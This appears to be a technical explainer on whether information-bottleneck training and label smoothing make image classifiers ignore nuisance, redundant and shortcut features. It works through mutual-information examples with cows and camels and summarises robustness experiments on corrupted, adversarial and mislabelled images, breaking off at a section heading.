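# Do information-bottleneck and label-smoothing training make models ignore nuisance and redundant features?

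## Nuisance, redundant and shortcut features, and the two training methods

Information-bottleneck training and label smoothing are two ways of training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. The information bottleneck penalises the model for keeping information about its input. Label smoothing softens the training target, so a picture of a cow might be labelled 95% cow and 5% camel instead of 100% cow. Proponents of both methods report that they make a model ignore nuisance features, which carry no information about the target, and redundant features, which add nothing once the model has a better one. They hope that such a model will then remain accurate on data that differ from its training data. Whether it does is a separate question, usually introduced with the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background.

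*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. A network can do well on these pictures by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. It recognised a cow on an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included water and seashore and no animal. They then trained a network on images from ten wildlife camera locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the animal images from those locations and 41% of the images from new ones. The background may be one cause of this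 gap, but it is probably not the only one, because the error still rose from 8% to 20% when they cropped the pictures to the animals.

### Four kinds of feature

A nuisance factor N affects the input X but is statistically independent of the target Y. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, write this as I(Y;N) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if a coin flip decides whether the photographer mirrors each picture left to right, mirroring changes almost every pixel but is equally common for cows and camels.

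A redundant factor does correlate with the target, but it adds nothing for someone who already has another factor. In symbols, I(R;Y) > 0 while I(R;Y|F) = 0, where R is the redundant factor, the bar means "given", and F is what Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, calls the informative factor. If people label the pictures by looking at the animal, the background is redundant given the animal's shape. Kudo takes this example from Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. (Both papers credit Beery and colleagues with having trained a network to tell cows from camels. They trained no such network.)

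A stable feature is one whose relation to the target stays the same across environments, where an environment is a data source such as a country, hospital or camera. Many papers call it an "invariant" or "core" feature. Formally, I(Y;E|S) = 0, which means that once the feature S is known, the environment E gives no further information about the target Y. Ahuja and colleagues require only that the average of the target given the feature be the same in every environment, which is equivalent for a two-class label. The feature's frequency may differ between environments. For example, a rule that recognises camels by their humps still works in a country with few camels.

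A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the target in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If B is the shortcut, then I(B;Y) > 0 in training, but I(Y;E|B) > 0 too, because the relation between B and Y changes with the environment E. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in green pastures, compared with 90% in another's.

Nuisance and redundancy are defined within a single data distribution, while stability is defined across several. A feature can therefore be both redundant and a shortcut, like the background in the cow pictures.

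Other papers define these features differently. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. They list three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can break. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use a narrower definition, in which a feature is spurious if, in training, it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. The cow's background does not meet that definition, because it adds no information about the label beyond what the cow's shape provides. A network can still rely on the background, so the broader sense is more useful here.

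### Counting the bits

To make these definitions concrete, suppose half the animals are cows and half are camels, so the label is one fair bit. Shape always matches the label, the background matches it 90% of the time, and a fair coin decides the mirroring. Ahuja and colleagues analyse the same example with only the shape and background.

Someone who sees only the background can guess the label correctly 90% of the time, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The label started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the background carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about it. Someone who has already seen the shape has no uncertainty left, so the background then carries 0 bits. The mirroring carries 0 bits whether or not they have seen the shape.

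Storing the shape takes 1 bit. Storing the background as well adds 0.47 bits rather than a full bit, because the shape already predicts most of it.

| What the model keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1 | 0.53 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 |
| Shape and background | 1.47 | 1 |
| Shape and mirroring | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2.47 | 1 |

The representation in every row except the first keeps all the available information about the label. Achille and Soatto call such a representation sufficient, and they call a sufficient representation minimal if it keeps the least information about the input. Here the minimal one is shape alone. A method that compresses as much as possible without losing information about the label should therefore drop the mirroring and the background, which is the main argument for the information bottleneck.

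That conclusion depends on the 90%. Suppose that in the training pictures every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Then shape and background are each redundant given the other. Encoding either one takes 1 bit and provides 1 bit of information about the label. The training distribution gives no reason to keep shape rather than background, so a perfectly compressed model may classify the animals only by whether there is grass.

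The background can stop being redundant if the labels are noisy. Suppose shape agrees with the recorded label only 80% of the time, while the background, with independent errors, still agrees 90% of the time. Shape alone then carries 0.28 bits about the label and the background alone carries 0.53, so a model with room for only one of them loses more by dropping the background. Ahuja and colleagues call the stable features in this case partly informative, as opposed to fully informative. They argue that stable features are fully informative in most datasets with human labels, with exceptions such as blurred pictures in which the labeller has to guess from the surroundings.

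### The information bottleneck and its trainable version

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed squeezing a signal through a short code that preserves what the signal reveals about some other quantity. In the form now common in deep learning, training seeks a representation T of the input that maximises

I(T;Y) − β I(T;X).

The first term rewards information about the target and the second charges for information about the input. The number β sets the price. (In the original paper β multiplies the label term instead, so a large β there means little compression, the reverse of its meaning here.)

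In the 90% world, a representation that keeps only shape scores 1 − β, one that keeps shape and background scores 1 − 1.47β, and one that keeps only background scores 0.53 − β. Keeping only shape scores highest for any β between 0 and 1, and an empty representation does when β is above 1. In the world where grass and cows always go together, keeping only shape and keeping only background tie at 1 − β.

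For photographs, nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each of them with a bound that a network can optimise, and the result is the variational information bottleneck (VIB). It works as follows. An encoder network takes an image x and outputs the mean and the spread of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, p(z|x). The program draws a random point z from that distribution, and this noisy point is the representation. A second network, the decoder, turns z into class probabilities q(y|z). Training minimises the average over the training examples of

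E[−log q(y|z)] + β · KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, the penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, averaged over the noise in z. Reducing it raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The reference distribution r(z) is fixed, and in the paper's experiments it is a standard Gaussian. This second term is an upper bound on I(Z;X). It is zero only if the encoder outputs the same standard Gaussian for every image, so that z contains no information about the image. To transmit any detail, the encoder has to move the mean away from zero or shrink the noise, and either change increases the term.

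The argument for dropping redundant features is about representations that keep the minimum information, and training may not get near that minimum in practice. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues found that the error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. The representation then held less than 3.3 bits, too few to identify one of ten digits. Their best models had an upper bound on I(Z;X) of between 10 and 100 bits. A bound can overstate the true value, so the models may have kept less than this, but the training did not guarantee that they came near the minimum.

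### Label smoothing

Ordinary cross-entropy training (many papers call it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation) uses hard labels: probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A classifier computes raw scores called logits and converts them into probabilities, and no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1. So the loss always falls a little further if the correct class's logit moves further above the others. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing to remove this incentive. With K classes and smoothing strength α, the target probability of class k becomes

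(1 − α) · [1 if k is the correct class, otherwise 0] + α/K.

The paper used α = 0.1 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so the target was 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other class. Label smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

The loss is still cross-entropy, now against the softened target, and it splits into two parts:

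(1 − α) · H(hard label, prediction) + α · H(uniform distribution, prediction),

where H is cross-entropy. The second part grows when the prediction moves far from uniform. As a result the loss has its minimum at a finite margin, the margin being how far the correct class's logit lies above the alternative's. For cows and camels with α = 0.1 the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the best margin is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, about 2.9. Under hard labels the best margin is infinite.

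Kudo argues that label smoothing acts as an information bottleneck on the model's output, even though it adds no noise and doesn't explicitly penalize information. Neither method's loss has a term that distinguishes shape from background, so if either method makes a model prefer shape, the preference has to come from the statistics of the training data or from the way networks learn.

### How to measure insensitivity

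Researchers have tested the claim with three methods that measure different things: probes, saliency maps, and accuracy after breaking the correlation.

A probe is a second model, often a simple linear one, that researchers train to read some property out of a network's internal activations. For the training methods discussed here, they usually attach it to the penultimate layer, from which the network computes its logits. If the probe can tell from those activations whether a picture was mirrored, the activations contain that information. A failed probe is weaker evidence because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it. A successful probe still needs a baseline, because a powerful probe can learn a good deal by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a control task in which the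 same probe trains on randomised labels.

The bigger limitation is that a probe can show that a network encodes a property, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when the property was random noise with respect to the network's task. The same experiments mildly support the bottleneck idea, because networks with smaller representations encoded less of the irrelevant property and did the main task just as well. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers have to intervene on a property to find out whether a network uses it. They must also decide in advance which property to look for.

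Redundant factors are also difficult to probe for, as Kudo acknowledges, because they correlate with the target, so any network that predicts the target well will appear to encode them. If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, a probe can guess the background with 90% accuracy from a network that keeps only shape, so the baseline should be 90% rather than 50%. One could probe cows and camels separately, since shape doesn't help predict the background within either group, but Kudo used saliency maps instead.

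A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input image that shows which regions most affected the output. Kudo used a common method called Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of a late layer raises the score of the chosen class. Such a map can show that a classifier responds to the animal rather than to the grass around it. It is of little use for features that are spread over the whole picture, such as mirroring or a slight tint. The viewer must also already suspect something for the map to help, a problem that *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises in its title.

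The most direct test is to break the correlation and measure the accuracy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they changed the positions, it fell to random guessing, so it had learned location, not shape. Geirhos and colleagues call it shortcut learning when a model learns a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

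Average accuracy can hide the problem even when the test set contains some exceptions. In the 90% world, a model that detects only grass is right 90% of the time but gets every cow on sand wrong. Many studies therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model does worst. The grass detector's worst-group accuracy is zero.

A fall in accuracy proves reliance on the shortcut only if nothing but the shortcut has changed. The wildlife cameras in Beery and colleagues' study differ in lighting and viewpoint as well as background. Tanaka and colleagues found a cleaner case, in which a model predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly while preserving their order changes the model's input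 but not the right answer. The share of variance that the model explained (R²) fell from 0.85 on the original functions to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both, which was worse than the first model on the original functions but better on the stretched ones.

Domain generalisation makes this kind of test the goal of training. The model learns from several environments and must do well on one it has never seen. Ahuja and colleagues state the aim as minimising the error in the worst of all possible environments. No classifier can achieve a low worst-case error unless the possible environments are restricted, because for any two-class classifier there could be an environment in which every label is the opposite of its prediction. The usual restriction is that some feature stays stable. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant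 risk minimisation (IRM), which tries to find such a feature by learning a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

### Shortcuts nobody can see

Networks trained on very large collections of images still learn shortcuts like the one in the old example of cows on grass. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied vision encoders, the networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other systems to use. They found that the similarity between two encoded images depends on the camera and on processing such as JPEG compression, as well as on content. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attribute this to correlations between content and both cameras and compression settings in the training data. In one large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures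 of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

To test this explanation, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 different JPEG settings and varied how strongly the setting depended on the class. When the setting did not depend on the class, it was a pure nuisance, and a probe could barely recover it from the trained network. As the dependence grew, the setting became a shortcut and the probe's accuracy rose. The network's classification accuracy also rose on test images with the same link between setting and class, but it fell on the original test images, and the drop was substantial once the link was strong.

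They also measured whether the models use a feature, separately from whether the feature is present in the encoding. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the encoded training images, once when the training images of its own class shared its compression setting and once when those of the other classes did. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much compression interferes with recognition, and it grew with the correlation. For camera settings in the captioned images, interference was consistently higher after training on a more strongly correlated subset, but the probe results were less conclusive, so probes alone would have given weaker evidence of the shortcut.

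In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, probes at different depths showed that information about the compression setting increased over the first three of five blocks of layers and then declined, so networks can discard some of this information without a bottleneck. In a network trained with a strong link between setting and class, the information kept increasing through the last block.

The traces can be removed, at least in part. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on ordinary ImageNet while randomly changing the colours of the images, blurring them and converting some to grey. The network became much less sensitive to both camera and compression, and its accuracy on a test set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. They chose this combination by adding alterations to a standard training recipe, or removing them, and measuring the effect. DINOv2, one of the vision encoders least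 sensitive to such traces, had been trained with the same combination.

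## Information-bottleneck training on occluded and corrupted images

Randomly altering training images removes a nuisance only if someone thinks of it before training. An information bottleneck should also remove nuisances nobody listed, and Achille and Soatto proved a bound that explains why. The bound applies only to features independent of the label, and only while the representation keeps all the information about the label.

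### Why compression removes nuisances

Let Z be a representation of the image X, Y the label, and N a nuisance that affects Z only through X. The proof has four steps.

1. Z comes from X alone, so it cannot contain more information about the label and the nuisance together than it contains about X. In symbols, I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The left side splits into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Therefore I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|N).
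3. N is independent of Y, so knowing N alone does not reduce the uncertainty about Y. For someone who already knows Z, learning N can only reduce that uncertainty or leave it unchanged. It follows that I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y), and so I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y).
4. If Z keeps all the label information, then I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), which gives the bound:

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

I(X;Y) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Each bit that the bottleneck removes from I(Z;X) therefore lowers the limit on nuisance information by one bit. In the earlier example, where the background matches the animal 90% of the time, the label carries 1 bit. A representation of shape and mirroring holds 2 bits about the image, which leaves at most 1 bit for a nuisance, and the mirroring uses all of it. A representation of shape alone holds 1 bit, so it can hold no information about any nuisance.

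Achille and Soatto also showed that when the image determines the label, some nuisance always reaches the limit. Any surplus bits are therefore about a nuisance, though it may be an odd one. The representation of shape and background has a surplus of 0.47 bits, which record whether the animal is standing on its usual background. That is equally likely for cows and camels, so it counts as a nuisance.

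The background doesn't count as a nuisance when it correlates with the label, so the bound on nuisance information doesn't cover it. If every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, a representation that encodes only the type of ground has no information beyond what predicts the label, and therefore none about any nuisance. A classifier using that representation would still label a cow on a beach as a camel.

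The bound can also fail if the representation loses label information. A representation that records only whether the image is mirrored holds 1 bit about the image, so the formula gives a limit of 0, but that bit describes only a nuisance. Penalising information is therefore not enough, and a very strong penalty can undermine the guarantee by removing label information too. Achille and Soatto point out that they assume the representation is still sufficient on the test data, not that those data follow the training distribution. Sufficiency may be impossible if the test data are very different from the training data. For example, the ground detector is sufficient in training but not at the beach.

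### Information Dropout

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, had already built a training method on this idea. Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen activations inside a network to zero during training. Information Dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number, and the network learns how much that number should vary for each image:

z = ε · f(x), where log ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x).

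The loss is cross-entropy plus β times a KL term, as in VIB. The two methods use different noise and different reference distributions for z. VIB draws its noise from a Gaussian around the encoder's output. For ReLU activations, Achille and Soatto chose a reference distribution that makes the KL term −log α(x) plus a constant whenever the activation is non-zero. Lower noise therefore increases the KL term, so the network should reduce noise only where precision improves the classification. Achille and Soatto kept α below 0.7 because too much noise made the networks generalise poorly.

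They first tried the method on Cluttered MNIST, whose images each contain one handwritten digit and 21 distractors. They trained a network on 50,000 of them and mapped the KL term at each position in its first three noisy layers. With a small β, information about both the digit and the distractors passed through. With a larger β, the layers dropped information about each distractor once they covered a large enough area of the image to identify it as a distractor. The maps then showed where the digit was. This is good evidence that the noise adapts to the image, but the KL term measures only how much information the layers let through at each position, not how the classifier uses it.

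Their second test used a probe. They made a dataset called Occluded CIFAR by placing MNIST digits over photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as ships and frogs. One network learned to classify the photograph, and a second network then tried to identify the digit from the first network's representation. As β increased, the second network did worse at identifying the digit, while the first made fewer errors on the photographs, which Achille and Soatto attribute to less overfitting. (Kudo later used this design to test label smoothing.)

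Achille and Soatto applied the probe to the representation with the noise on, to measure the noise's effect. They also ran the photograph classifier with the noise off, but the probe results do not show how much of the digit remains readable in that case. The digit was a pure nuisance, so the experiment does not test redundant features or shortcuts.

In their later paper, Achille and Soatto estimated the nuisance information directly instead of measuring a probe's accuracy. They covered MNIST digits with ten small squares at random positions and trained a discriminator network to classify whether a representation came from an image with a given pattern of squares or from a random image. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two cases, the representation contains little information about the squares. The discriminator's output can be converted into an estimate of this information, I(Z;N).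 They penalized the information stored in the weights of the network that produced the representations, which they prove also limits the information in the representations. As they strengthened the penalty, the estimate of I(Z;N) fell while the label information stayed constant, as the theory predicts. They warn that the estimate has no guaranteed accuracy.

They also trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces and then reconstructed the faces from its representation. Under a stronger penalty the reconstructions kept the hair colour, sex and expression but had new backgrounds and hairstyles.

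### Corrupted and adversarial ImageNet images

These experiments used small images and artificial nuisances. Fischer and Alemi ran a much larger test on ImageNet in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), using a variant called the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). Fischer had proposed CEB in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020), based on the hypothesis that models generalise badly partly because they retain too much information about their training data.

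CEB maximises

I(Z;Y) − e^(−ρ) · I(Z;X|Y),

where a lower ρ means a stronger bottleneck. The penalised quantity, I(Z;X|Y), is the information about the image beyond what the label reveals. It equals I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), which is the limit on nuisance information in step 3 above, so CEB directly penalises an upper limit on what the representation can hold about any nuisance. In practice, training adds Gaussian noise to the penultimate layer and pulls each image's activations towards a learned centre for its class. VIB pulls all images towards the same reference distribution. At test time the noise is off.

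Fischer and Alemi trained 86 ImageNet classifiers, 6 with ordinary cross-entropy and 80 with CEB at various strengths. Some also used AutoAugment, a set of automatic image alterations. They tested the models on three harder sets of images:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that exploit common weaknesses of ImageNet models, such as relying on a texture that often accompanies a class.
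- The adversarial images come from an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to push the model towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

The table gives error rates in per cent, with ordinary training first and CEB second. The attack column is for the version of the attack that limits how much each pixel can change.

| Network | Original images | ImageNet-C, average | ImageNet-A | Attack |
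|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 → 22.8 | 60.9 → 56.9 | 96.8 → 94.9 | 99.5 → 91.0 |
| ResNet-50, AutoAugment | 22.5 → 21.9 | 50.8 → 49.0 | 94.2 → 92.0 | 99.4 → 97.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.4 → 21.6 | 56.8 → 51.9 | 93.4 → 91.5 | 99.4 → 83.8 |
| ResNet-152, AutoAugment | 20.7 → 19.9 | 45.2 → 43.3 | 87.1 → 86.5 | 99.4 → 83.8 |
| ResNet-152, double width, AutoAugment | 20.7 → 19.3 | 45.5 → 41.8 | 84.6 → 82.0 | 99.3 → 79.3 |

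CEB improved every number in the table. The comparison slightly favours CEB, because each CEB figure comes from the best of ten bottleneck strengths and each ordinary figure from a single model. But Fischer and Alemi chose the strength by accuracy on the original images, not robustness. CEB models were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy, on both original and corrupted images.

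Part of the gain on corrupted images comes from the classifier being better overall. The gap between the error on corrupted and original images is a fairer measure, and it shrank by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points for the networks in the table. Altering the training images helped more than the bottleneck did. For ResNet-50, AutoAugment alone cut the average error on corrupted images by about 10 points, CEB alone cut it by 4, and adding CEB to AutoAugment cut it by a further 1.8. The benefit of CEB also varied with the type of corruption. In the ResNet-50 without AutoAugment, CEB reduced the error under Gaussian noise from 67.3% to 59.6%, but under glass blur only from 72.3% to 71.5%.

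The adversarial results depend on the strength of the attack. The table's figures come from a 10-step attack. Fischer and Alemi's February 2020 preprint of the same paper used a 20-step attack, and nearly all the ResNet-50 models, with or without a bottleneck, scored below 1%. ResNet-152 with CEB still scored about 17%.

The bottleneck can also be too strong for a model to train. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB models on CIFAR-10, and all those with ρ below 1 had only chance accuracy. Among the models that trained successfully, a lower ρ (a stronger bottleneck) gave more robustness to attacks at about the same accuracy on normal images. Fischer and Alemi also report that larger networks can be trained with stronger bottlenecks.

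### What robustness to corruption shows

These results are at best indirect evidence for Achille and Soatto's bound, even though a corruption that affects all classes equally is a nuisance by definition. The bottleneck limits information about the training images, and hardly any of those have the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A representation can ignore everything irrelevant in clean photographs and still change under heavy noise, because training did not cover heavy noise.

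Accuracy on corrupted images is also an imperfect measure of insensitivity to the corruption. A network may classify a foggy image correctly while still encoding that it is foggy. Heavy blur can destroy the detail that separates two breeds of dog, so that even a network insensitive to blur itself will make mistakes. Fischer and Alemi measured accuracy and calibration, and a probe like the one for Occluded CIFAR would be needed to tell whether the representation still encoded the corruption. CEB also adds noise to the penultimate layer during training, which may make the classifier tolerate small disturbances regardless of what information the layer contains.

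Adversarial attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they can fail against a model that isn't robust if its defence merely makes that gradient useless. To check for this, *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* tested a CEB model on adversarial images made against two other models. The CEB model resisted these images even better than it resisted direct attacks, which suggests that its robustness is real.

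The same paper has one test on new natural images, which is more relevant to reliability. A CIFAR-10 model with a strong bottleneck (ρ = 0) scored 97.5% on the usual test set, and one with a weak bottleneck (ρ = 5) scored 97.1%. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for the same task, they scored 93.6% and 91.9%. The stronger bottleneck's advantage grew from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, but this compares only two models, each the best of three runs.

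None of these tests breaks a known link between a shortcut and the label. ImageNet-A comes closest, since many of its images have misleading textures. CEB lowered the error on ImageNet-A by at most 2.6 points and left it above 80%.

### Later variants

Later work has mostly changed how the bottleneck measures or distributes information. In *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck*, Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues (2023) describe a method in which the network sets how many dimensions of the representation to use for each image. They reason that a representation with too few dimensions cannot hold what the task needs, while one with too many has room for nuisances. They report better accuracy and robustness than VIB on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Another variant, the nuisance-extended bottleneck, encodes the nuisance in a separate representation.

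Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, added a second bottleneck between the representation and the classifier's output. It adds a loss term that rewards less confident predictions, so it resembles label smoothing. They compared their method with VIB, CEB and ordinary training on ImageNet and on film reviews, with five runs per setting. All three bottleneck methods made models more robust to attacks but mostly lowered accuracy on normal test data. The new method lowered accuracy the least, but it did worse than VIB and CEB against one targeted attack.

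The loss of accuracy contrasts with the gains Fischer and Alemi found. A likely reason is that Weingarten and colleagues froze an ordinarily trained encoder and trained only the layers after it. A bottleneck added at that stage can filter the features the encoder has learned, but it cannot change which features the encoder learns.

### When the image determines the label

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. Researchers usually judge a compressed representation by the IB curve, which gives the most information about the label that any representation can hold for a given amount of information about the image. Representations on the curve count as optimal. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that when each image has exactly one correct label, useless representations also lie on the curve.

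In the cows and camels example, a representation cannot hold more bits about the label than about the image, or more than the label's 1 bit. The curve therefore rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then stays flat. A representation that gives the correct label with probability α and is otherwise blank holds α bits about the image and α bits about the label, so it lies on the curve. At α = 0.5, it is blank for a random half of the animals and still counts as optimal for the amount of image information it holds.

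These representations also contain no information about any nuisance. This follows from step 3 of the proof, because all their information about the image is information about the label. The objection therefore does not contradict Achille and Soatto's bound. It shows that a representation can be optimally compressed and insensitive to every nuisance without being a good basis for classification.

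In the deterministic case, the corner is the best solution for every β between 0 and 1, so changing β should make no difference until the representation collapses. Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a noisy layer of two units. As they varied β, they found only three kinds of solution: one with no compression, one at the corner with a separate cluster for each digit, and one with no information at all. When they squared the compression term, making the objective I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)², they also reached points in between. At these points the network merged digits into fewer clusters, but the groups made little sense. One run put 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and the other eight digits together, and other runs grouped them differently.

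One reply, which Kolchinsky and colleagues make themselves, is that compression may still help generalisation or robustness. They offer the squared term as a way to control compression, and Samaddar and colleagues adopted it. Another reply is that if the goal is to discard as much as possible without losing label information, the corner is the right solution, and the standard objective reaches it without careful tuning of β. A third is that labels are not always deterministic, because people disagree about some images and label smoothing deliberately softens the targets. This reply is weaker than it looks, since Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that their results hold approximately when the labels are nearly deterministic. Most training sets are deterministic anyway, because each image appears once, with one label.

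The strongest reply for practical purposes is that a network has to compute the label from pixels. The half-blank representation is easy to define, but it requires a network that already labels every image correctly, and the network in the MNIST experiment could not represent it. What a real network learns depends on its architecture, noise and training, which probably also explains why nuisance information fell gradually with β in the Occluded CIFAR experiment, although the exact objective predicts no gradual change. But this dependence also means that evidence for insensitivity has to come from experiments on trained networks, not from a position on the IB curve.

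### Wrong labels

A bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the recorded label, so it also depends on the labels being right. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, trained VIB on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human workers. VIB's accuracy was 86.1% when about 9% of the labels were wrong and 73.8% when about 40% were wrong. In another test, they replaced half of the labels at random. An ordinary network reached 79.4%, but VIB with β = 0.01 fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

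The collapse seems to depend on the strength of the penalty, because elsewhere in the paper VIB reaches 72.6% with the same share of random labels. The comparison with ordinary training at 40% noise is also unclear, because the ordinary network scored 77.8% and the paper reports both 73.8% and 79.3% for VIB in different places. So the experiments show that wrong labels hurt VIB and that a strong penalty can make training fail, but not that wrong labels always hurt VIB more than ordinary training.

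Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy with two encoders, one meant to capture the correct labels and the other the errors. It reached 88.0% on the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels. Correcting the labels with an existing method before training VIB reached 91.2%, but that combination was much easier to fool with adversarial images.

Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern can also lead a bottleneck to keep a shortcut, because the shortcut helps predict the labels. This can happen in the earlier case of blurred pictures, where labellers guess from the surroundings.

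## Label smoothing tested on occluded and cluttered images

Kudo treats label smoothing as a bottleneck on the model's output. The representation T is a single class, drawn at random with the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives a picture 95% for cow and 5% for camel, T is "cow" in 95% of draws. Kudo proves that label smoothing compresses T optimally, but the proof covers only the output. The evidence that the inside of the network also becomes less sensitive to nuisance and redundant factors comes from two experiments.

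### Two changes to the loss

Kudo connects label smoothing to VIB through a third method, the confidence penalty, which subtracts β times the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the cross-entropy loss. This rewards the model for spreading probability over more classes. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) tested the penalty on six benchmarks.

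Write p(T|x) for the predicted probabilities, u for the uniform distribution over the K classes, and q(y|T) for the decoder that turns T into a prediction of the label y. For one training image, and leaving out constants, the three losses are:

- VIB: −E[log q(y|T)] + β · KL( p(T|x) ‖ u )
- Confidence penalty: −log E[q(y|T)] + β · KL( p(T|x) ‖ u )
- Label smoothing: −(1 − α) · log E[q(y|T)] + α · KL( u ‖ p(T|x) )

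E is the average over draws of T. VIB normally learns its decoder q, but Kudo fixes it at 1 if T is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The average of q is then the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so the first term of the last two losses is ordinary cross-entropy. The confidence penalty differs from VIB in the order of the logarithm and the average, and label smoothing differs from the confidence penalty in the direction of the KL divergence.

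Pereyra and colleagues had already pointed out the second change in 2017. It matters most for very confident predictions. If a model gives the correct one of ten classes a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%, the confidence penalty's divergence is 2.60 bits and label smoothing's is 2.67. If the model instead gives each wrong class a probability of one in a million, the confidence penalty's divergence rises only to 3.32 bits, about its maximum, while label smoothing's rises to 14.6. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) note in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* that label smoothing puts an infinite penalty on a probability of exactly zero.

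The direction seems to make little difference to accuracy. Meister and colleagues tuned the strength of both methods on machine translation. On French-to-English talks, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 35.2 without either method, 37.5 with label smoothing and 37.4 with the confidence penalty. Pereyra and colleagues found that the confidence penalty did slightly better on images and clearly better on language modelling, while label smoothing did slightly better on translation and one of the speech tasks.

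Swapping the logarithm and the average changes the loss substantially. With Kudo's fixed decoder, any draw of a wrong class gives log 0, or minus infinity, so the VIB loss is infinite unless the model puts all its probability on the correct class. No choice of β can make the model compress any further. With the logarithm outside the average, putting 91% probability on the correct class gives a loss of only 0.14 bits. Label smoothing therefore resembles VIB in form, but with this decoder the two losses have quite different solutions. Kudo describes the three methods as qualitatively similar and proves the optimality of label smoothing separately.

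### Why label smoothing stays on the IB curve

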